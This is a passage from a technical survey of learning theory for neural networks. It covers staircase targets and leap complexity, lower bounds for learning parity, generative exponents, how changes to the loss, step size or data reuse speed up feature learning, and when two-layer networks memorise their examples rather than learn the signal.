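When there are several signal directions, learning one early can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the leap of a target. Suppose we write the target as a sum of products of coordinates and add the products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any product introduces, when the order is chosen to make this number as small as possible.

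The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 1 on random signs because each term adds one new coordinate. Abbe and colleagues call such a target a staircase. The term x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone has leap 4, and XOR has leap 2. For Gaussian inputs, a new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its Hermite polynomial, so He₄(x₁) has leap 4, which equals its information exponent. The sum He₂(x₁) + He₂(x₂) + He₂(x₃) + He₃(x₁)·He₈(x₃) has leap 2, although its last term has degree 11, because that term adds no new coordinate.

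The target x₁ + x₁x₂ shows the mechanism for a ReLU neuron with a = 1 whose weights other than w₁ have norm 1. The term x₁ pushes w₁ with a strength of about 0.5 from the first step. The push on w₂ multiplies the term x₁x₂ by x₂, which leaves E[x₁σ′(w·x)], the correlation between x₁ and whether the neuron is on. This correlation is only 0.004 at w₁ = 0.01 but rises to 0.19 once w₁ reaches 0.5, and w₂ then grows about as easily as w₁ did.

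For x₁x₂x₃x₄ there is no first coordinate to find alone. All four pushes are of order d^(−3/2), or one in a million at d = 10,000. Adding easier terms to the target therefore makes it easier to learn, as the example counts of Abbe and colleagues show for six coordinates (without logarithmic factors):

| Target | Leap | SGD on a network | Kernel methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | d⁶ |
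| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | d⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | d⁶ |

The general rule behind the middle columns is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues expect SGD with one example per step and the squared loss to need about d^(ℓ−1) steps to learn a target of leap ℓ, or about d steps if ℓ = 1, except for special values of the coefficients. Their earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), showed that leap 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning with a number of examples proportional to d.

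The proof for larger leaps assumes Gaussian inputs and a target that is a sum of nested products, with leaps of at least 2 between them. The algorithm trains the layers one after another and clips the first-layer weights, which makes it depend on the choice of coordinate axes. The step size is constant and tuned to the largest leap, so the proof uses more steps for the smaller leaps than they should need.

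An unmodified training run did better than the proof guarantees. Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a 300-neuron network at once, on inputs of d = 100 random signs. The target's terms brought in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates, and the loss fell in four drops, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. This matches the conjecture with a single constant step size, and they do not know why SGD achieves this.

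*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* draws a similar line between easy and hard targets for deep networks. In its small-start limit, only the first- and second-order correlations between a layer's input and the label drive early training. If that input has D degrees of freedom, a random direction has a squared overlap of only about D^(−j) with a given component of degree j, so higher-order terms nearly vanish from the average gradient. The easy targets are those with an information exponent of at most 2. Depth can make more targets easy, because a term of high degree in the raw input may have low degree in the features of an earlier layer. For example, in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the last term is the product of the first two. Depth doesn't help with a parity of four coordinates on its own, because it has no second-order correlation for the first layer to pick up.

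### The lower bound for parity

A lower bound for learning parity applies to gradient descent on any architecture. It uses the statistical-query model, in which the learner chooses a function φ(x, y) with values in [−1, 1] and receives its average with an error of up to τ. Each coordinate of a minibatch gradient is roughly the answer to such a query, with τ about 1/√B for batch size B.

Since y is +1 or −1, any query has the form φ₀(x) + y·φ₁(x), and only the average of y·φ₁(x) depends on which k coordinates form the parity. As with fixed features, the squared correlations of φ₁ with the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation above τ. For the others, the average of φ₀ is an acceptable answer. One query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and the learner needs about τ²·C(d, k) queries, where C(d, k) is the number of possible sets.

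With d = 1,000 and k = 4, there are about 41 billion possible sets of 4 coordinates. The gradient of one neuron amounts to 1,000 queries, so finding the right set in a single step requires a batch of at least about 41 million samples.

For a network of fixed width trained for log d steps on batches of d examples, the number of queries times the batch size is about d²·log d. That is enough for XOR, but for k ≥ 3 it falls short of dᵏ by at least a factor of about d/log d. Changing the activation, depth or initialization does not help, because the argument does not depend on the form of φ. Barak and colleagues conclude more generally that gradient descent on any architecture, with a constant level of noise, takes time at least d^Ω(k), meaning d to a power proportional to k.

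The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination on noiseless labels, although Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes rely on noisy sparse parities being hard for every algorithm to learn. It also assumes uniform inputs, and networks can learn parities efficiently under some more favourable distributions. The bound depends on the number of candidate parities, so it does not rule out learning the parity of all d coordinates, where there is only one candidate.

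### Transforming the label

With the squared loss, the gradient depends on the label only through products y·h(x), which theorists call correlational queries. Methods limited to these queries need about d^(r/2) examples for r ≥ 2, unless they make exponentially many queries. When labels are real-valued, a learner can avoid this limit by first applying a function to the label, such as squaring it.

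*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent r* to measure how much this helps. It is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 for which the average of Heⱼ(u·x) over inputs with the same label is nonzero for some range of labels. Equivalently, it is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce, so it never exceeds r.

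For y = z³ − 3z, the information exponent is 3, but y is above 2 exactly when z is above 2. If we replace the label with 1 when y > 2 and 0 otherwise, the new label has correlation 0.054 with z, so r* = 1. For y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the label is the same for z and −z, so no transformation of it correlates with z. But y is above 3 only when z² > 6, so a threshold at 3 gives a label that correlates with z², and r* = 2.

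For the same reason, the trick does not help with parity. Any transformation of a label y that takes only the values +1 and −1 has the form α + βy, so it only rescales and shifts the label's correlations with functions of x.

Some targets remain hard, such as y = z²·exp(−z²), which has r* = 4. Each label below the maximum could come from two values of z², one on each side of 1. Given the label, the probabilities of these values are inversely proportional to their distances from 1, so the average of z² − 1 is zero for every label.

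| Label | r | r* | One-pass SGD, squared loss | Best efficient methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| z times independent Gaussian noise | none | 2 | fails | d |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |

The example counts omit logarithmic factors. The last column follows from two results in the 2024 paper. No statistical-query method that runs in polynomial time can find the direction with far fewer than d^(r*/2) examples, and a spectral algorithm succeeds with about that many, or d if r* = 1. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for the target in every row. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues built smooth functions with any chosen generative exponent, but a polynomial's exponent is at most 2.

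An exponent of 2 guarantees the right power of d but does not determine the constants. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that, with heavy label noise, efficient methods can need far more examples than the information-theoretic minimum even when r* = 2. The same happens for sums of one-direction functions, where the difficulty is telling the directions apart.

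### Changing the loss

The simplest way to transform the label is to change the loss. The Huber loss, for example, clips large labels. The label y = He₄(z)/√24, which has variance 1, has zero correlation with z² − 1. Clipping y at ±1 changes the correlation to about −0.4, mainly because it shrinks the very large labels at |z| > 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the sum of two such terms, one in x₁ and one in x₂. They trained a network with four neurons and a cosine activation at d = 200, 300 and 500, and recorded the largest overlap between any neuron and either signal direction. With the squared loss, the median over 10 runs stayed near 0 even at 80 examples per dimension. With the Huber loss, it jumped from near 0 to near 1 at about 20 examples per dimension for all three values of d.

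The contrast is large, and the constant ratio n/d supports a required n proportional to d, though only over a narrow range of dimensions. A high score does not show that the network recovered both directions, because one neuron that finds one direction is enough to produce it.

This remedy changes only the loss, so it stays very close to ordinary training. But one fixed loss has to suit the target, and the proof by Zhang and colleagues does not cover targets in which the right transformation for one direction depends on directions found earlier.

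### A larger step size

Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, found that the step size alone can move an algorithm from one exponent toward the other without a change of loss. Their algorithm, alternating SGD, handles each new example in two moves. It first updates the second-layer weight with step size η, and then uses the updated weight in the gradient for w. With a starting at 1, the push on w is

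y·σ′(w·x)·x + η·y²·σ(w·x)σ′(w·x)·x.

The second term contains the squared label. For the target He₃, squaring lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, so the second term moves the overlap h at a rate of order η·h, while the first moves it at a rate of order h². At the starting overlap of 1/√d, the second rate is larger once η exceeds about 1/√d.

Below that threshold, the algorithm needs about d² examples, as ordinary one-pass SGD does. Above it, the number falls as d/η², which is close to d when η is of order 1. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs 100 million examples at η = 0.01, a million at η = 0.1 and 10,000 at η = 1. In a simulation with one neuron at d = 50, the number of examples was flat in η up to a critical value and then fell like 1/η², which matches the theorem.

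Unlike alternating SGD, standard SGD computes both layers' gradients from the old weights, so no example's label ever multiplies itself. Alternating SGD also discards the updated second-layer weight after each example. With a batch of B examples, only 1/B of the products would pair a label with itself, so the helpful term would shrink by a factor of B. The proof also assumes a polynomial activation with suitable coefficients and rescales w to length 1 after each step.

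Squaring the label is not always enough. Tsiolis and colleagues obtain powers of the label up to y^D from a sparsely connected network with D layers, but their result requires conditions on the activations that are hard to check. Taking two gradient steps on the same example has a similar effect, again only if the first step is large enough.

### Reaching the lower bound in log d steps

For generative exponents of 3 and above, gradient methods for networks had not reached the d^(r*/2) bound. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) closed the gap up to logarithmic factors for every generative exponent. After a number of steps proportional to log d, a constant fraction of their neurons have an overlap that tends to 1 as d grows.

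Plain minibatch SGD fails because, even after a suitable transformation of the label, the signal at a random start is as weak as for a parity of r* coordinates, so the batch size has to exceed d^(r*−1).

They reduce the sampling error by perturbing the weights. At each step, they replace a neuron w with many copies that point in nearly random directions, each with a small component along w, of relative size d^(−1/4). They compute the gradient for every copy on the same batch and average the results. Two random copies are almost perpendicular, so polynomials of degree r*−1 in their inputs are almost uncorrelated, and much of the sampling error cancels in the average.

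The average signal shrinks by a factor of about d^(1/4), but the noise shrinks by d^((r*−1)/4). For r* = 4 and d = 10,000, the signal shrinks by a factor of 10 and the noise by 1,000. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises by a factor of 100, which reduces the required batch size by a factor of 100² = 10,000, from d³ = 10¹² to d² = 10⁸.

From there the overlap grows by at least a constant factor per step, so the power-law wait disappears even for r* = 4. This is consistent with the growth law dh/dt = c·h^(r−1), which describes a single unperturbed neuron taking small steps. Chen and colleagues instead rescale each gradient to length 1 and use a step size above 2, so a weak but accurate gradient moves the neuron as far as a strong one.

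In simulations on y = z²·exp(−z²), the number of examples needed to reach a given overlap grew roughly as d², as the theorem predicts for r* = 4. If the signal direction has only q nonzero coordinates, with q well below √d, a variant of the method needs about q^(r*) examples.

However, the method differs greatly from ordinary SGD. It uses a specially designed random loss and an activation without Hermite terms below degree r*, which requires knowing r* in advance. The second layer stays fixed at a tiny value, and the theorem concerns the overlap, not the error of a trained network. Each neuron has on the order of d^((r*+1)/2) copies, which is 10 billion for r* = 4 and d = 10,000. Chen and colleagues interpret the copies as groups of neurons that share their gradients in a much wider network.

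| Method | Examples for He₄(u·x), up to logarithms | Changes to ordinary SGD |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD, squared loss | d³ | Rescaled weights in the proof |
| Huber loss | About 20d in the test with two directions | A different loss; the proof also trains the layers separately |
| Alternating SGD with η of order 1 | d | Second layer moves first on each example, then resets |
| Perturbed weights | d | New loss and activation, many copies of each neuron, rescaled gradients |

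## Using the same examples more than once

Most of the proofs so far assume new examples at every step, whereas practical training goes over the same data many times. Reuse matters because a gradient step changes the network's response to the examples used to compute it. Reusing examples can therefore reveal a direction that would take far longer to find with new ones. It can also let the network memorize individual training examples without learning anything that applies to new inputs.

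### A second step on the same batch

Take a neuron with second-layer weight 1, in a network whose output is close to zero, and let it make one step on B Gaussian examples. Its response to training example i, which is w·xᵢ, changes by

(η/B) · Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(w·xⱼ) (xⱼ·xᵢ).

The term with j = i is about (ηd/B)·yᵢ·σ′(w·xᵢ), a multiple of the example's own label, because xᵢ·xᵢ is about d. For every other example, xⱼ·xᵢ has a random sign and a size of only about √d, so the other terms together add a random amount of order η√(d/B). With η = 1 and σ′(w·xᵢ) = 1, the j = i term is about a third of the label when B = 3d, and about a ten-thousandth of it when B = d² and d = 10,000.

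If the second step uses the same batch, σ′ depends on the label, because the label is now part of the response. The second push therefore looks like an ordinary push in which some nonlinear function of the label has replaced the label. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, give the simplest version, a neuron that starts at zero and takes both steps on one example. The second step adds

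η · y · σ′(c·y) · x, with c = η·σ′(0)·‖x‖².

For a smooth activation, expanding σ′ gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on. The step size must be of order 1/d here so that c is of order 1.

Reusing examples helps, for instance, when the target is y = z³ − 3z, with z = u·x. The averages of y·z and y²·z are both zero, but the average of y³·z is 324. The y³ term therefore pushes the neuron along u from the start, as if the target had a linear part.

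A ReLU neuron has no such expansion, but the effect is similar. The first step lowers the neuron's response to examples with negative labels, and the neuron switches off for some of them. If it switched off for every example with a label below −2, the average of y·z over all examples would change from 0 to −0.43. A nonzero average of either sign is enough to identify the direction.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this mechanism. When n is proportional to d, two steps on the same batch give the first layer a non-vanishing overlap with every direction that correlates linearly with some polynomial of the label. The theorem assumes a smooth activation whose derivatives at zero are all nonzero, and a suitable step size and weight decay. Alternating SGD has a similar effect within a single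 pass over the data.

Their experiments used one ReLU neuron, d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, and averaged over 32 runs:

| Target | Fresh batch at every step | Same batch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | finds the direction | finds the direction |
| z³ − 3z | does not | finds it in two steps |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | does not | does not |

In the second row, the run with fresh batches saw more data and still learned nothing in the time shown.

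The last target fails because it is even, and a similar symmetry prevents learning XOR and longer parities on Gaussian inputs. For example, flipping the signs of both x₁ and x₂ does not change the label x₁x₂x₃, so no function of the label can correlate with x₁. For a sum g(x₁) + g(x₂), a few steps can find the direction (1, 1) but not (1, −1), because swapping the two coordinates does not change the label.

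Lee and colleagues extended the argument from finding a direction to predicting the target accurately. Their layer-wise SGD with reused batches learns any polynomial of one projection of the input from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the width it needs grows only as a power of log d. For other targets it needs about d^(r*−1) examples, where r* is the generative exponent. Each neuron has its own polynomial activation, so the theorem does not apply to a standard network.

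In an experiment closer to practice, they trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on z³ − 3z with the squared loss. Training for 16,384 steps on one fixed dataset gave a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD with batches of 8 did not find the direction even with a number of examples of order d². Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that reuse could reduce the number of examples to about d^(ℓ/2) at best, where ℓ is the leap, and both 2024 papers disprove this.

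Kovačević and colleagues point out that the two-step mechanism does not fully explain why reuse helps, because one-pass SGD with a suitable loss can transform the labels just as well. The mechanism also cannot remove the log d factor for phase retrieval, since that target is even. Any gain there has to come from many passes over the data.

### How many examples full-batch training needs

Full-batch training with the capped quadratic activation provides such a gain, since it needs only order d examples. Kovačević and colleagues also bounded the number of steps gradient descent on the squared loss needs when the weights start very small. While the weights are small, each step multiplies the component along u by about 1 + 6η and the other components by about 1 + 2η. The overlap therefore grows by a factor of roughly exp(4ηt) in t steps, and at d = 10,000 it takes about 1.15/η steps to rise from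 0.01 to order 1.

The weight vector also has to reach the right length, and the whole search takes at most a constant times log(d)/η steps. After that, the squared error shrinks by a constant factor per step and tends to zero with n/d held fixed. In simulations with 10 examples per dimension, the number of steps did grow like log d. The proof starts from a weight vector of length d⁻¹⁵, which is 10⁻⁶⁰ at d = 10,000. The simulations started from length d⁻².

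Reusing examples reduces the number needed by a factor of log d compared with one-pass SGD. This factor is about 9 at d = 10,000, so unknown constants could easily outweigh it. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* calculates the constant for full-batch gradient descent, which is the ratio n/d at which it first finds a hidden direction. The paper covers directions that no transformation of the label reveals, and networks of fixed width whose second layer is not trained.

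In the first few steps, the network learns any easier directions and partly fits the training examples. The gradient then becomes small, and the curvature of the training loss determines what happens next. For a single neuron, the Hessian of the training loss has the form

H = (1/n) · Σᵢ g(yᵢ, w·xᵢ) · xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where g depends on the loss and the activation. This resembles the label-weighted covariance matrix, except that the weight on each example also depends on the neuron's current response. Above a threshold value of n/d, H has a negative eigenvalue separate from the rest, and its eigenvector overlaps with the hidden direction. The loss curves downward along that eigenvector, so a small overlap can grow exponentially. Below the threshold, no eigenvector of this kind exists.

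For phase retrieval with the Huber loss, the predicted thresholds are:

| Method | Examples per dimension (n/d) |
|---|---|
| Best efficient algorithm known | 0.5 |
| One neuron with activation 9·(1 − exp(−z²/9)) | 3.6 |
| One GeLU neuron (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU) | 6.0 |

The experiments used d from 1,000 to 4,000, with 60 runs per setting and at most 1,000 steps per run. A run counted as a success if its overlap reached 0.5. For both activations, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 around the predicted ratio, which corresponds to 24,000 examples for the GeLU neuron at d = 4,000. Starting the GeLU neuron from the best spectral estimate of the direction reduced the number of examples needed about fivefold. Much of the data requirement therefore comes from the random start.

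The early steps make the direction harder to find. For the GeLU neuron, the threshold is 4.35 examples per dimension at the starting weights, rises to 5.85 after ten steps, and levels off at about 6.05. Gradient descent effectively runs a spectral method that weights each example by g, and the best possible weighting would need only 0.5 examples per dimension. The activation, the loss and the step size all affect the threshold because g depends on them.

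The location of the threshold in the Hessian is a theorem for any fixed number of steps. The result for the long-time limit also assumes that the early dynamics settle down. The argument connecting the eigenvector to what gradient descent does over about log d steps is still heuristic, though simulations support this argument for a single neuron.

### When the network memorises its examples

So far, "noise" has meant the input directions that carry no information about the label, which are the same for every example. In work on overfitting, the word often means the random vector that each training example contains. This vector lies in the noise directions but differs from one example to the next. If a neuron turns toward the vector of example 7, the network fits example 7 better but does no better on new inputs.

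When d is much larger than n, the n random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the network can fit every example separately. With fresh batches this would not even lower the loss, because no example is used twice.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, study a model that separates the two kinds of learning. Each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch is y·μ, where μ is a fixed signal vector and y = ±1 is the label. The other is a random Gaussian vector ξ, perpendicular to μ, with standard deviation ν per coordinate. The signal-to-noise ratio compares their lengths:

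SNR = ‖μ‖/(ν√d).

Every neuron applies the same weights to both patches and adds the two results. The activation is σ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q > 2, the second-layer weights stay fixed at +1/m or −1/m, and gradient descent uses all n examples at every step. Each step can only add multiples of μ and of the training vectors ξᵢ, so a neuron with a positive second-layer weight always has the form

w = w⁰ + γ·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁·ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙ·ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖².

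Here w⁰ is the starting vector, γ measures how much signal the neuron has learned, and ρᵢ measures how far it has memorised example i. While the loss is still near its starting value, both coefficients start growing slowly and then accelerate:

- γ grows at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖²·(w·μ)^(q−1).
- For an example with label +1, ρᵢ grows at a rate proportional to ‖ξᵢ‖²·(w·ξᵢ)^(q−1)/n.

The factor 1/n appears because μ occurs in every example, while ξᵢ occurs in only one. However, ξᵢ is usually much longer than μ, which favours memorisation.

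The growth laws show which coefficient reaches order 1 first. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀, the initial responses are about σ₀‖μ‖ and σ₀ν√d. The signal then takes a time of order 1/(σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q), and memorisation takes n/(σ₀^(q−2)·(ν√d)^q). The second time divided by the first is n·SNR^q, so the network learns the signal first when this number is well above 1. Cao and colleagues proved the following, up to logarithmic factors, for a training loss of ε:

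| | n·SNR^q well above 1 | n·SNR^q well below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal coefficient γ | reaches order 1 | stays small |
| Memorised coefficients ρᵢ | stay small | reach order 1 |
| Training loss | at most ε | at most ε |
| Test loss | at most 6ε + exp(−n²) | stays above a positive constant |

The training loss looks the same in both columns. With q = 3 and n = 1,000, the boundary n·SNR³ = 1 is at SNR = 0.1, ignoring constants. When the signal is 20% as long as the noise vector, n·SNR³ is 8 and the network learns the signal. When it is 5% as long, n·SNR³ is 0.125 and the network memorises its examples.

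The theorem requires d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴ for q = 3, which is 10¹⁶ with 10 neurons in each group and 1,000 examples. This requirement comes from the proof, and the scaling argument works without such a large dimension.

An activation that is flatter near zero makes weak signals harder to learn. At SNR = 0.1, the condition requires about 1,000 examples when q = 3 and 10,000 when q = 4. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) obtained the corresponding condition on n·SNR² for q = 2 in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, which gives 100 examples. They proved that below that threshold, plain gradient descent drives the training loss to zero while the test error remains at or above 0.24.

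Huang and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can avoid this failure if it flips each training label independently with a small probability at every step. A flipped label pushes the network away from its current answer, and the push is stronger when the network has fitted that example more confidently. Memorisation then stops at a constant level while the signal keeps growing. The training loss never becomes small, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−C·d/n²) for some constant C. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n², up to logarithms, and the method needs more steps than plain gradient descent takes to fit the training set. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, label flipping improved an image classifier's accuracy, and the improvement grew with the noise.

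### Memorisation on XOR data

*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) replaces the single signal vector with four. The signal patch is ±(a + b) for one class and ±(a − b) for the other, where a and b are perpendicular, so no linear classifier does better than chance. A fraction p of the labels is wrong in both the training and test data. The network uses ordinary ReLU neurons and again fits the whole training set, including the wrong labels.

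With ReLU, growth does not accelerate in the same way, and the network learns the signal and memorises the examples together. The test error depends on which part dominates the response to a new input. After long training, ignoring a logarithmic factor that both quantities share, the bounds of Meng and colleagues give

- a response to the signal patch of about n‖μ‖²/(ν²d),
- a weight vector of length about √n/(ν√d), so a random response to a new noise patch of about √(n/d).

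The square of the ratio between the two responses is n‖μ‖⁴/(ν⁴d), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal patch. If this number is above a constant, the test error exceeds p by at most exp(−C·n‖μ‖⁴/(ν⁴d)), so memorising the wrong labels adds almost nothing to the test error. If it is below a smaller constant, the test error exceeds p by at least a fixed amount.

With d = 10,000 and n = 50, the boundary is at ‖μ‖ ≈ 3.8ν, ignoring constants. At that boundary, the signal is less than 4% as long as the noise vector.

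Meng and colleagues informally compare their result with sparse parity. Setting ‖μ‖ = ν gives a requirement of order d examples, compared with order d² for kernel methods. But their theorem also requires d to be at least of order n², which rules out n of order d. The proof therefore does not cover this comparison.

Their simulations suggest that the condition holds more widely than the proof covers. They trained networks with 40 neurons in each group on data with 10% of the labels flipped, varying n from 4 to 598 with d = 200, and then d from 10 to 406 with n = 80. Both times, the boundary between high and low test accuracy followed a straight line when they plotted the quantities that the condition compares. Many of these settings had d smaller than n². The cosine between the two classes' signal directions was also 0.8, while the theorem with this condition requires it to be less than 0.5.

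### Checks before reusing data

The effect of reusing examples depends first on n/d. If n is many times larger than d, the weights after a full-batch step depend only weakly on any one example's label, and a few passes over the same data behave almost like steps on fresh data. If n is only a few times d, reuse can speed up learning, but the network can also fit individual examples.

If the target is even, two steps on one batch will not find the direction. Training needs enough examples to pass the threshold and enough steps for the overlap to grow. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* shows how long this can take for a GeLU neuron at d = 5,000. With 5 examples per dimension, the overlap stayed near zero. It rose at around step 300 with 10 per dimension and around step 100 with 15. In both of those runs, the training loss fell well before the test loss, so stopping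 early would have missed the learning.

Nobody knows the signal-to-noise ratio of real data, but held-out examples can be used to detect memorisation directly. For ±1 labels and a ReLU neuron with second-layer weight 1, one step raises the average of y·(w·x) by about ηd/(2B) more on the batch it uses than on new examples. With η = 0.1 and B = d, that is 0.05 per step. If the gap keeps growing while the average on held-out examples stays at zero, the network is memorising. More examples or random label flips may then help, but lowering the training loss will not.

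The second layer needs separate data for the same reason. After the first layer trains on a reused batch, its responses to those examples already depend on their labels, so a second layer trained on the same examples can fit a correlation that new inputs lack.

Dandi and colleagues note that real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass can behave like repeated use of the same examples. An experimenter who wants a true one-pass baseline should remove near-duplicates first.
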